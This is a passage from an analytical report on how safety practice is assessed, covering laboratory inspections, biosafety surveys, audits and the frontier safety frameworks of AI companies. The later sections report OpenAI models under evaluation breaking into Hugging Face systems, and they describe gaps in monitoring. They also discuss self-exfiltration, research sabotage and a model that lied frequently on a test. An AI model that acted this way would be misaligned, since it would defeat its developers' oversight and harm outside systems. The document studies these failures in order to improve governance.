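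The system's weakness was that nobody made a written record of a minor incident unless it came up in an official inspection. The weekly checks by each laboratory's own safety representative were not entered in the database, so a lapse could count as repeated only if somebody remembered the earlier ones. One committee member pointed out that a person could get five oral warnings from five different people for the same problem and never have to fix it.

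The scientists wanted it this way because they feared that a system that kept every record would automatically treat trivial lapses as serious. Their concern was reasonable, because laboratory members who expected a permanent record would probably hide more. The university could have recorded minor lapses by type and laboratory, without names, to find patterns without keeping a file on anyone.

The chain of command had a similar gap. A facilities coordinator, half joking, described to the committee what happened when a professor answered every complaint with "don't bother me". The safety representative would go to the departmental coordinator, both would go to the department head, and the head would go to the department's "all powerful" safety committee, which consisted largely of other professors who did not want to be bothered either. The head of radiation protection could remember only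 three cases reaching the university-wide committee in more than 25 years.

Professors complained, with reason, that many recurring findings concerned broken hood sashes or eyewash stations, which only the university's facilities office could repair. That office was notoriously behind with its work. Some of the "persistent non-compliance" in any set of inspection records therefore reflects repair delays outside the laboratory's control.

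Long lists of small faults can also hide a serious one. Two months before Sangji's death, inspectors reported 31 findings in Harran's laboratory. Apart from the missing coats and an excess of flammable liquid, Huising and Silbey say the findings concerned matters such as signs, waste tags, first-aid kits and crowding. Most of the list was housekeeping, and a professor could have mistaken all of it for that.

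Eastern's final audit shows how much an outsider can miss. Beforehand, the safety staff chose professors they expected to perform badly for a practice audit, both to see how bad their answers would be and to make them less likely to appear in the official sample. The official auditors found full compliance. They also found that many professors and some administrators did not know the system well, but they gave this less weight because the system could identify such people and respond to them. The finding of full compliance therefore reflected the system's design more than what professors knew or did.

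Huising and Silbey nevertheless think Eastern kept its standards high. In their account, coordinators and safety specialists surrounded the uncooperative professors and corrected problems on the spot, so it mattered less that nobody held the professors to account. That is plausible, but they give no injury or exposure figures to support it.

### Biosafety surveys

Inspectors usually see only their own institution, so researchers use questionnaires to compare many laboratories. *State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories* reports one of the most complete surveys. In September 2023 the European reference laboratory for prion diseases sent 25 questions to the directors of 31 national laboratories, and all of them replied.

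The deaths of three laboratory workers, one in Italy and two in France, from variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, prompted the survey. The French workers had accidents 7.5 and 15 years before their symptoms began. No accident was recorded in the Italian case. With delays this long, workers and their colleagues cannot learn from experience that a technique is dangerous, so these laboratories should rely on written procedures more than most.

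The highest biosafety level was 3 in 18 of the laboratories and 2 in 11, and two had not determined their level. Most safeguards were more common in level 3 laboratories, which also did at least as well as level 2 laboratories on every question about training and managing staff. But the differences were usually small. Five of the level 2 laboratories had done more than their level required, which narrows the gap. The groups are also so small that one laboratory's answer changes the percentage by 9 points at level 2 and almost 6 at level 3.

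A laboratory is supposed to determine its biosafety level by assessing the risks of its work. Of the 31 laboratories, 29 had determined their level, but only 19 had carried out a biosafety risk assessment. Almost a quarter had no procedure for avoiding sharp tools or reducing the danger from them, although at least one known accident was a stab from such a tool. Of the 30 laboratories that did diagnostic work, 17 had specific procedures for pathology, where staff handle infected tissue directly.

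The true figures are probably worse, because the directors were describing their own laboratories, the organizers knew who had answered, and nobody checked the replies. Most of the questions asked whether a procedure existed, so a laboratory with a manual that nobody opened would have scored as well on them as one where everyone followed it.

Organizers of a US national conference have repeatedly surveyed laboratory scientists and safety staff about barriers to better safety. Almost half of each group chose "competing priorities", the most common answer, and apathy came second. The British level 3 staff who blamed workload and time pressure gave a similar answer. Scientists who fill in a safety questionnaire at a conference probably care more about safety than their colleagues do.

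These surveys cannot establish whether the procedures themselves work. The Biosafety Research Road Map, a project involving the World Organisation for Animal Health, the World Health Organization and the London policy institute Chatham House, has looked for evidence that supports them. For each pathogen or small group of pathogens, its reviewers searched for studies of how it infects people, the infectious dose, past laboratory infections and escapes, and what kills it. They found basic gaps in the evidence for many pathogens, including on the infectious dose. They did not work out what share of standard procedures is based on tests.

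If no test supports a number in a manual, the number may be somebody's old habit, written down and copied from one manual to the next. Such a procedure has the authority of a document but no more evidence behind it than a tacit norm. Dugway's written method for killing anthrax spores did not reliably work.

### Safety-climate questionnaires

Tacit norms are harder to survey than procedures because a director cannot tick a box to confirm that a norm exists. The usual substitute is a questionnaire on safety climate, employees' shared perception of how much their organization really values safety. Employees typically answer questions about whether managers act on safety concerns or whether people have to take risks to finish on time. Hundreds of studies, mostly in industry, have compared the answers with accidents and behaviour.

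Clarke (2006), in *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance*, pooled 32 studies. Safety climate had correlations of between 0.4 and 0.5 with following safety rules and taking part in safety activities, but only about 0.2 with accidents. A correlation of 0.2, when squared, means that climate scores and accidents share about 4% of their variation. The link with accidents was consistent only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

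Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that injuries predicted an organization's later safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague hurt have reason to doubt that managers care, so a poor climate score may partly reflect accidents that have already happened. The link between climate and injuries looked stronger when questionnaires included items unrelated to climate, and weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Perceived commitment from managers was the most dependable predictor of injuries.

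Many of these studies take the climate score and the measure of behaviour from the same person on the same form. Someone in a good mood about work may rate both highly, which probably inflates the correlations between climate and rule-following. Correlations with injury counts may instead be too weak, because people who expect blame may not report an injury, and a workplace with a bad climate can then look safe.

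An organization can still use these questionnaires to compare its departments or notice when one department's answers get worse. A 4% overlap is far too small for an outsider to certify a laboratory as safe. The studies also count cuts, falls and burns among large workforces, and provide almost no evidence about a rare release of a pathogen.

### What auditors see

An inspector looks at a workplace. An auditor looks at the system that is supposed to keep the workplace safe, and mostly works from documents and interviews. To learn how this goes wrong, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, read 44 reports on major accidents and picked out every statement about what an audit could have done but did not. They found nine such failures, which fall into four groups:

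- auditors misjudged how serious a threat was;
- auditors did not press for action on known problems that were getting worse;
- people were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered;
- auditors concentrated on paperwork and not on critical hazards, or missed a threat altogether while praising the organization.

Hutchinson and colleagues use "failing silently" to mean missing a threat while giving praise. This may be the most harmful failure, since an organization that receives a good report has less reason to look again.

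Investigations of two accidents in 2005 found that earlier audits had concentrated on paperwork. After an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, an independent panel reviewed BP's American refineries and found that auditors had mainly checked compliance and whether the required management systems existed. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a petrol tank overflowed and exploded after its gauge stuck and the backup switch failed. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that audits there "did not test the quality of the systems" or check whether anyone was using them. An auditor could have confirmed that a system for testing switches existed without asking to see a switch tested.

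Hindsight and selection bias limit this evidence, as they do other research on accidents, so the 44 reports can show how audits fail but not how often.

The mismatch also exists where there has been no explosion. In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes studied Norwegian companies and their external audits. The companies mostly relied on workers' experience to manage safety and had few formal documents. The auditors mostly looked for formal documents and gathered their evidence from the levels of management above the workers. Such an auditor could fail a company with excellent unwritten practices, or pass one that had written a good manual just for the audit.

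In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) offered Australian inspectors a distinction between the safety of work and safety work. The safety of work covers whatever directly affects whether someone gets hurt, such as the surroundings, the tools, the people nearby and the way someone does the task. Safety work covers activities that organizations carry out in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, inductions and injury statistics. Safety work can prevent an injury only through a chain of steps. A written method statement, for example, can do so only if people read it and work differently on site as a result.

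Provan and Rae argue that organizations often do safety work to show a client or an inspector that they are safe, to show themselves that they care, or to keep a management system running, rather than to make work safer. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for Queensland's workplace regulator, Provan (2020) uses the term "safety clutter" for procedures and activities that pile up without making work safer. He once came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. He adds that clutter can raise the risk, because it gives people a low opinion of safety measures in general.

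The two researchers say that there is "very, very little specific evidence" linking safety work to the safety of work. They accept that some of it makes a big difference, but say it is hard to know which parts. The randomized inspections in California cut injuries, which is evidence that outside pressure can change the work itself. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in English health care, says that aviation, nuclear power and rail achieved enormous reductions in harm after regulators made formal safety management compulsory. These industries also acquired much better equipment, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. But it is a reasonable warning against treating all formal safety work as theatre.

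Another obstacle for inspectors is that work changes when they arrive. Provan and Rae describe crews who repair water pipes at the roadside. Even staff from the crews' own company have to phone the supervisor to find out where a crew is, so the crew always knows that someone is coming.

American hospitals provide unusually good figures on this effect. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined nearly 2,000 surprise visits by the organization that accredits most of the country's hospitals. Among older patients, 7.03% of those admitted during a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The gap was wider in major teaching hospitals, at 5.93% against 6.41%. The differences are small, but hospitals did not know the dates and could not have arranged to admit healthier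 patients. Staff apparently did something better during the visits and then stopped. Assessors who arrive unannounced therefore have only a few hours before staff know they are there and may start to work differently.

### Ways to reach unwritten practice

Assessors have several methods that get closer to what people really do. Each of them costs more than reading a manual.

The most direct method is to watch people work. As in the cockpit audits, the observer should know the job and have no power to punish. A laboratory could borrow an experienced scientist from a similar group for a week. The visitor would notice if people spun virus samples without sealed containers, which a safety officer with a checklist might miss. But the visitor may share the field's bad habits and so overlook them. Pairing the visitor with someone from another field would help.

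Confidential interviews can reveal rare events that an observer would have to wait months to see. The interviewer should come from outside the chain of command, because people's answers depend on what they expect to happen as a result. Provan spoke with field staff at one company who said that they reported only what they could not hide. They would presumably have told their own managers something else. In health care, what managers learn from informal conversations and passing remarks is called "soft intelligence". NHS Providers' *Culture and problem sensing* says that organizations that use it well already have the evidence of what needs urgent attention.

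Staff from Colorado State University's biosafety office visit laboratories to get to know the scientists and offer support, and they report that later dealings go more smoothly. People who study biosafety have proposed extending this into "listening tours", in which safety staff make clear that they are not conducting an audit and ask a group to teach them about the hazards in its field. The only evidence of a benefit so far is the staff's own account. Even when scientists trust the interviewer, they cannot describe habits they have stopped noticing.

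Assessors can avoid some of that by asking about one real case. AMSJ's *Safety Audits Differently*, from the Australian mining press, suggests that auditors ask people to describe one occasion when a procedure worked well, or when the work was difficult, instead of asking whether the company has a procedure. American hospital surveyors go further with what they call a tracer. They choose a patient, follow that patient's route through the hospital, and question the staff who gave care at each stage.

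In a laboratory, the tracer could follow a decision. An assessor picks one shipment of killed bacteria from the past month. The assessor has to choose the case, since staff would naturally offer their best one. The assessor then asks who decided that the bacteria were dead, what evidence that person had, who else looked at it, and what would have stopped the shipment, and compares the answers with the records and with one another. At the CDC laboratory in 2014, asking these questions would probably have exposed the missing study plan within an hour. The same method would suit an AI developer's decision to release a model.

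Unannounced drills test what people do in rare situations. In 2015 and 2016 New York City's health department sent actors into 49 hospital emergency departments to describe symptoms and recent travel that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection. In 95 drills, staff gave the patient a mask and moved them to an isolation room 78% of the time. They did so in 88% of drills when they asked about recent travel, and in 21% when they did not. The hospitals' written plans could not have shown how much depended on asking about travel. A laboratory could stage a spill of harmless dyed liquid to see whether anyone warns the neighbours and calls the safety office. Members of Med Laboratory would probably have warned the neighbours, but they often did not call the safety office. Drills take up staff time and can cause alarm, and staff who feel tricked may cooperate less afterwards.

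The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on assessing safety culture at nuclear sites recommends combining documents, questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and observation. The assessors first describe the culture as they find it and only then compare it with the agency's picture of a good one, because if they began with the standard, they would tend to notice only what it mentions. Using several methods also lets them learn from contradictions. If the manual requires two people for a task, interviewees say there are usually two, and an observer sees one, each source provides information that the others could not. The agency's teams come by invitation on agreed dates, so they have the same problem as any expected inspector.

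### How much one check should change an assessor's mind

A small calculation with illustrative figures shows why the method matters so much. Suppose half of all laboratories are sound, meaning people there actually work safely. Safety documents are complete in 95% of the sound laboratories and 80% of the unsound ones, because documents are fairly easy to produce. An assessor visits a laboratory and finds that its documents are complete.

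Let p be the share of laboratories that are sound, s the chance that a sound one passes the check, and u the chance that an unsound one passes. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a laboratory that passes is sound:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)u).

After a pass on the document check, the probability that a laboratory is sound is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.40), or about 54%. The assessor started at 50%, so reading the documents achieved very little. If the assessor instead watches people work, and 85% of sound laboratories and 30% of unsound ones pass this check, a pass raises the probability from 50% to 74%.

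| Check | Sound laboratories that pass | Unsound laboratories that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete documents | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Direct observation | 85% | 30% | 74% | 18% |
| Observation with advance warning | 85% | 70% | 55% | 33% |

In the last column, documents look more useful than the first result suggests. A laboratory that can't produce complete documents is probably unsound, and an assessor can find this out with little effort. Checking documents is therefore a sensible way to decide where to look first, though a poor way to confirm that a laboratory is sound. Requiring every laboratory to have complete documents would make the check less useful even for deciding where to look, because unsound laboratories would then make sure to produce them.

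The third row assumes that advance warning lets 70% of unsound laboratories behave well for a day. Observation is then hardly better than reading the documents, although it costs far more. It is unknown whether warning has an effect that large. The change in the hospitals during surveyors' visits was real but small.

Repeating a good check helps a great deal if the results are independent. A laboratory that passes two independent, unannounced observations has an 89% chance of being sound. Two visits in the same week to the same two people would not be independent, since whatever made the first misleading would probably affect the second.

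How to interpret a failed observation also depends on how many laboratories are sound to begin with. If 90% are sound, a laboratory that fails one direct observation still has a 66% chance of being sound, because the many sound laboratories produce more failures by bad luck than the few unsound ones produce by bad practice. An inspector who closed laboratories after a single failure would be wrong two times out of three. If a laboratory fails a second independent observation, its chance of being sound falls to 29%.

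## What AI developers have put in writing

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish frontier safety frameworks and follow them. Twelve have published one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six others that made the promise, including the French company Mistral, had not yet done so.

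In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests its models for it. The company commits to having certain safeguards ready before it goes further with any model that has the capability.

### The three leading frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI is to "halt further development"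 until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

That rule is firm, but other parts of OpenAI's framework leave more room for judgment. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses each model's capabilities and safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The same version gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds, stopped tracking persuasion, and moved nuclear risks to a list of research topics.

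Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the firmest of the three on stopping development. In the May 2025 version, the company promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which replaced it in February 2026, drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports instead. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

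Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave competition as a reason for the change.

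GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research institute, favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. It also warns that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky's argument is credible, because anyone whose test result could stop a costly project has a reason to want a result that lets it continue. But Anthropic could instead have relieved this pressure by keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

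Google DeepMind loosened its wording in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared it with the version before:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantially faster progress than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
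| Safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | The company will update it | The company may update it if it thinks this necessary |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Comparison with competitors | No provision | A small added risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

Of the twelve frameworks, only Google DeepMind's covers all four areas of risk that the researchers looked for, including harmful manipulation. It also explains why particular capabilities need particular levels of security.

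Outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a loosening like NASA's unless they know the reasons for the revision. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions, and it argued publicly for dropping the pause. Google DeepMind gave no such explanation, and Stelling and colleagues accept that the company may have simplified the public text without changing what its staff do.

### What a score of documents measures

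Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. A company gets 0% for a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Statements worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will".

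The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic's score is for an earlier version of its policy that still included the pause.

The researchers also asked what a company would score if it copied the best existing text on every point. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and company j scores sᵢⱼ on it, this "peer ceiling" is

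Σᵢ wᵢ × maxⱼ sᵢⱼ,

which came to 54%, three times the median. Much of what most frameworks lack is therefore already in somebody else's. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, probably because companies can copy board committees and internal auditors from banks and airlines.

The ceiling is not much higher because every company left some things out. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and none stated the probability of severe harm it would accept. The median for measures against loss of control, meaning a model that escapes human direction, was 6%.

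The ceiling may also make the industry look better than it is. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five that lead in capability. A company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model gives up little by promising a great deal. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organization behind the scoring, helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

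A high score shows that a company has written down the right kinds of commitment, but Stelling and colleagues state that it doesn't show whether the thresholds are sensible or whether anyone observes them. For example, xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Stelling and colleagues add that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with good documents. Rankings also depend on what material assessors count. Meta scored 21% in this study, just above Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, also considered research and other conduct and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

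The limits matter most for risk culture, which the researchers also scored from text. NVIDIA got the highest mark, 75%, largely for writing that it embeds "risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff, interviews engineering teams and holds safety drills. xAI got 50% for saying that it might survey employees, and Anthropic got 50% for compulsory security training. Eight of the twelve developers got 10% or less. xAI also got 50% on a separate criterion for leaders' attitudes, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security".

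These marks measure what a company writes about its culture. A company whose engineers routinely stopped one another's risky experiments would get no marks for it if nobody had written this down. The marks for speaking up are more useful because they concern arrangements that somebody could verify. Anthropic got 90% for offering an anonymous channel, protecting people who use it from retaliation, and promising not to use contracts to stop staff from criticizing its safety. A lawyer could check the contracts, but only staff can say whether they feel able to use the channel.

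### How laws turn promises into duties

Three American states have passed laws about frameworks, and the European Union has a code that companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent audits. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by The Paypers, sets out New York's rules and compares them with California's.

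| Instrument | Main duties | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; make no misleading statements about compliance; report incidents within 15 days | Whether known conduct contradicts the company's own text |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Whether a framework exists, and whether the company reported an incident on time |
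| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | What an auditor with inside access found |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria; promote a "healthy risk culture" | Whether the framework covers the required subjects |

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The state's regulators mostly learn of breaches from incident reports, whistleblowers or the company's own publications. Audits could reveal more, since Illinois auditors will be able to ask for records the public never sees, but past audits in other industries often focused on paperwork.

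Of these duties, only the European one on risk culture directly concerns tacit norms, and it is the hardest to check. NVIDIA's score suggests that a company can satisfy a reader with a paragraph. An official who wanted more evidence could ask for several years of anonymous staff survey results and for examples of projects that somebody stopped. The surveys would be better at revealing a sudden decline in one team than at showing that a company was safe.

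### Whether binding text makes companies write less

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, the company uses this document to comply with the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. She describes the compliance document as much less detailed than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes in May and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

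A simple model shows why a company might do this. Suppose that a written promise to pause is worth R to the company in reputation. There is a chance p that the company will one day have to pause, at a cost C, and breaking the promise would cost it B. Faced with the choice, the company would take the cheaper option, so it gains from writing the promise only if

R ≥ p × min(C, B).

As an invented example, suppose a written promise is worth $5 million to a company (R), there is a 20% chance that it will be tested (p), and keeping it would then cost $100 million (C). Without a law, breaking the promise costs $10 million in embarrassment (B). The expected cost is $2 million, so the company writes the promise and would break it if tested. A $1 million fine raises the expected cost only to $2.2 million and changes nothing. If lawsuits and penalties bring B to $40 million, the expected cost is $8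 million and the company drops the promise. If B is $150 million, the company would keep the promise if it had written one, but it doesn't write one because the expected cost is $20 million. Heavier penalties alone can therefore remove the promises they would have enforced. The remedy is for the law to require the promise as well as punish its breach.

The model does not account for conscience, and the evidence that law caused the thinner documents is circumstantial. Google DeepMind and xAI both loosened their frameworks in 2025, before any of the state laws took effect, and Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause concerned competitors. California's fines are very small compared with these companies' revenue. If legal caution explains the separate documents, the companies probably fear lawsuits and an official finding of violation more than the fines.

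The legal documents have made every specific sentence a legal risk, so even careful companies have reason to leave sentences out. A document with little detail is therefore a weaker warning sign at an AI company than in a laboratory.

People who accept this problem disagree about the solution. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball thinks it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that lawmakers did not prescribe the contents, because the technology changes too fast for them to define good standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies. Her model is American accounting, where an expert private board writes the rules under a federal regulator. Such a board would meet Ball's concern only if it could revise its standards about as fast as the companies release models. Without such standards, an auditor would have to check each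 company against the company's own text, and a company could pass by writing an undemanding one.

### One clause and two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI skipped a safeguard its own framework required, and so may have broken SB 53. The safeguard concerned misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them.

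The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model. According to the adjacent risks column, such a model could get past OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI interpreted this to mean that the safeguard is required only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguard. It also called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

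The watchdog's reading is better. The requirement includes no condition about autonomy, and the reference to autonomy explains why the safeguard is useful. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since a safeguard against a particular danger makes little sense where the danger can't arise. A third passage slightly supports the watchdog's reading. Under long-range autonomy, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response if a model has High capability in any tracked area, but the column is headed "Potential response".

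Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, gives mixed results. The model completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But an outside security company, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

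OpenAI used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because the tests had not shown autonomy. The second standard is riskier, and resembles the one the Challenger engineers faced when they had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the clause applied, because it applies to large-scale internal deployment and only OpenAI knows how widely its staff were using the model. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts still doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

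More precise wording would have helped, but even a numerical limit can be disputed. xAI had set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in a particular test. According to Gallagher, it then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. In both cases, no one outside the company had the authority to settle what the rule meant before the release. Safety committees at some universities do this for biological research, though imperfectly.

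### The pause on Astra

OpenAI's rule about Critical models had its first test in August 2026, with a model called Astra. News reports described a pause triggered by a threshold, but OpenAI's own statements describe something more complicated:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI suspends research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restores them case by case |
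| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra and pauses Astra work that does not yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI formally designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

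OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that the framework had some effect. The company published its assessment the day after reaching it, and outsiders could compare the announcement with a definition OpenAI had published more than a year earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accordingly described the slowdown as required by the framework.

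The two-week pause is harder to credit to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause to the incident, in which Astra had played no part. The accident therefore seems to have contributed to the pause at least as much as the written threshold did.

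Whether OpenAI kept the rule depends on how one reads it. The rule required development to halt until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some work and continued the rest under stricter controls, such as isolated computing environments and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. It could reasonably argue that those controls were the specified safeguards. But it had never published what a Critical standard must include, so it was writing the standard while deciding whether it had met it. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning that revision, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

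The August statements contained information that scoring the framework could not have provided. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not previously covered all training and other uses of models with tools. It estimated that the expanded system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That considerable commitment of computing power is better evidence of effort than a sentence about culture.

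Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which observed that neither company was stopping. In February, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause alone, so outsiders had less text to check that response against.

Karnofsky argues that firm thresholds press companies to deny dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did declare a model Critical, which counts against the strongest form of that argument. But it made the formal designation four days after the large run restarted, when it already considered its safeguards sufficient, so the designation was no longer likely to stop much work. Those dates fit Karnofsky's argument, but they fit equally well with OpenAI's explanation that it needed the extra weeks to gather evidence. An auditor with access to the company's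 computing logs could at least establish which Astra work stopped on 7 August and when each part restarted.

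## Evidence on actual practice at AI developers

Most of what outsiders know about daily work at AI developers comes from the companies' answers to questions, from people who have resigned, and from accounts of things that went wrong. In each case someone chooses what to reveal, so these sources are most useful where a reader can compare them.

### What the companies report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies twice a year and sends them a questionnaire. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

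Three of the questions concerned broad internal deployment, the stage at which many teams inside a company use a new model for ordinary work. OpenAI answered that outside testers finished their safety tests after its staff had begun using the model broadly. Only one other company answered that question, and it said its outside tests came first. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI reverse the order.

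OpenAI gave the same answer about timing in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, but for a different reason. It pointed to its framework, which calls for extra safeguards during development only for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. By the summer it accepted that staff use of a High cyber model is a risk in itself, because such a model might succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It also said that it uses a strong model to monitor its internal coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for staff. The monitor reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning, and alerts people to actions that go against the user's intent. OpenAI wrote that this covered "all standard internal coding agent deployments".

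In July, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, and in August OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all training and other uses of models with tools. The earlier answer was accurate, since an agent that helps an engineer write code is different from a model undergoing tests. But the only sign of the gap was the word "standard," so the answer would have reassured a reader who wanted to know whether OpenAI monitored its models.

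The institute also asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. Its panel of seven reviewers separately graded the companies on their frameworks:

| Company | Company's own answer | Reviewers' grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | C |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | B− |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | C− |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | C+ |
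| Z.ai | No framework published | D− |

It is easier to claim full implementation of a document that requires little, and Google DeepMind had loosened its text the year before. OpenAI gave its modest answer more than a year after publishing its current framework, perhaps because it was slower to implement the framework or because it read the question more strictly. Anthropic and Meta did not name the parts they had yet to implement, although they were asked to on the form.

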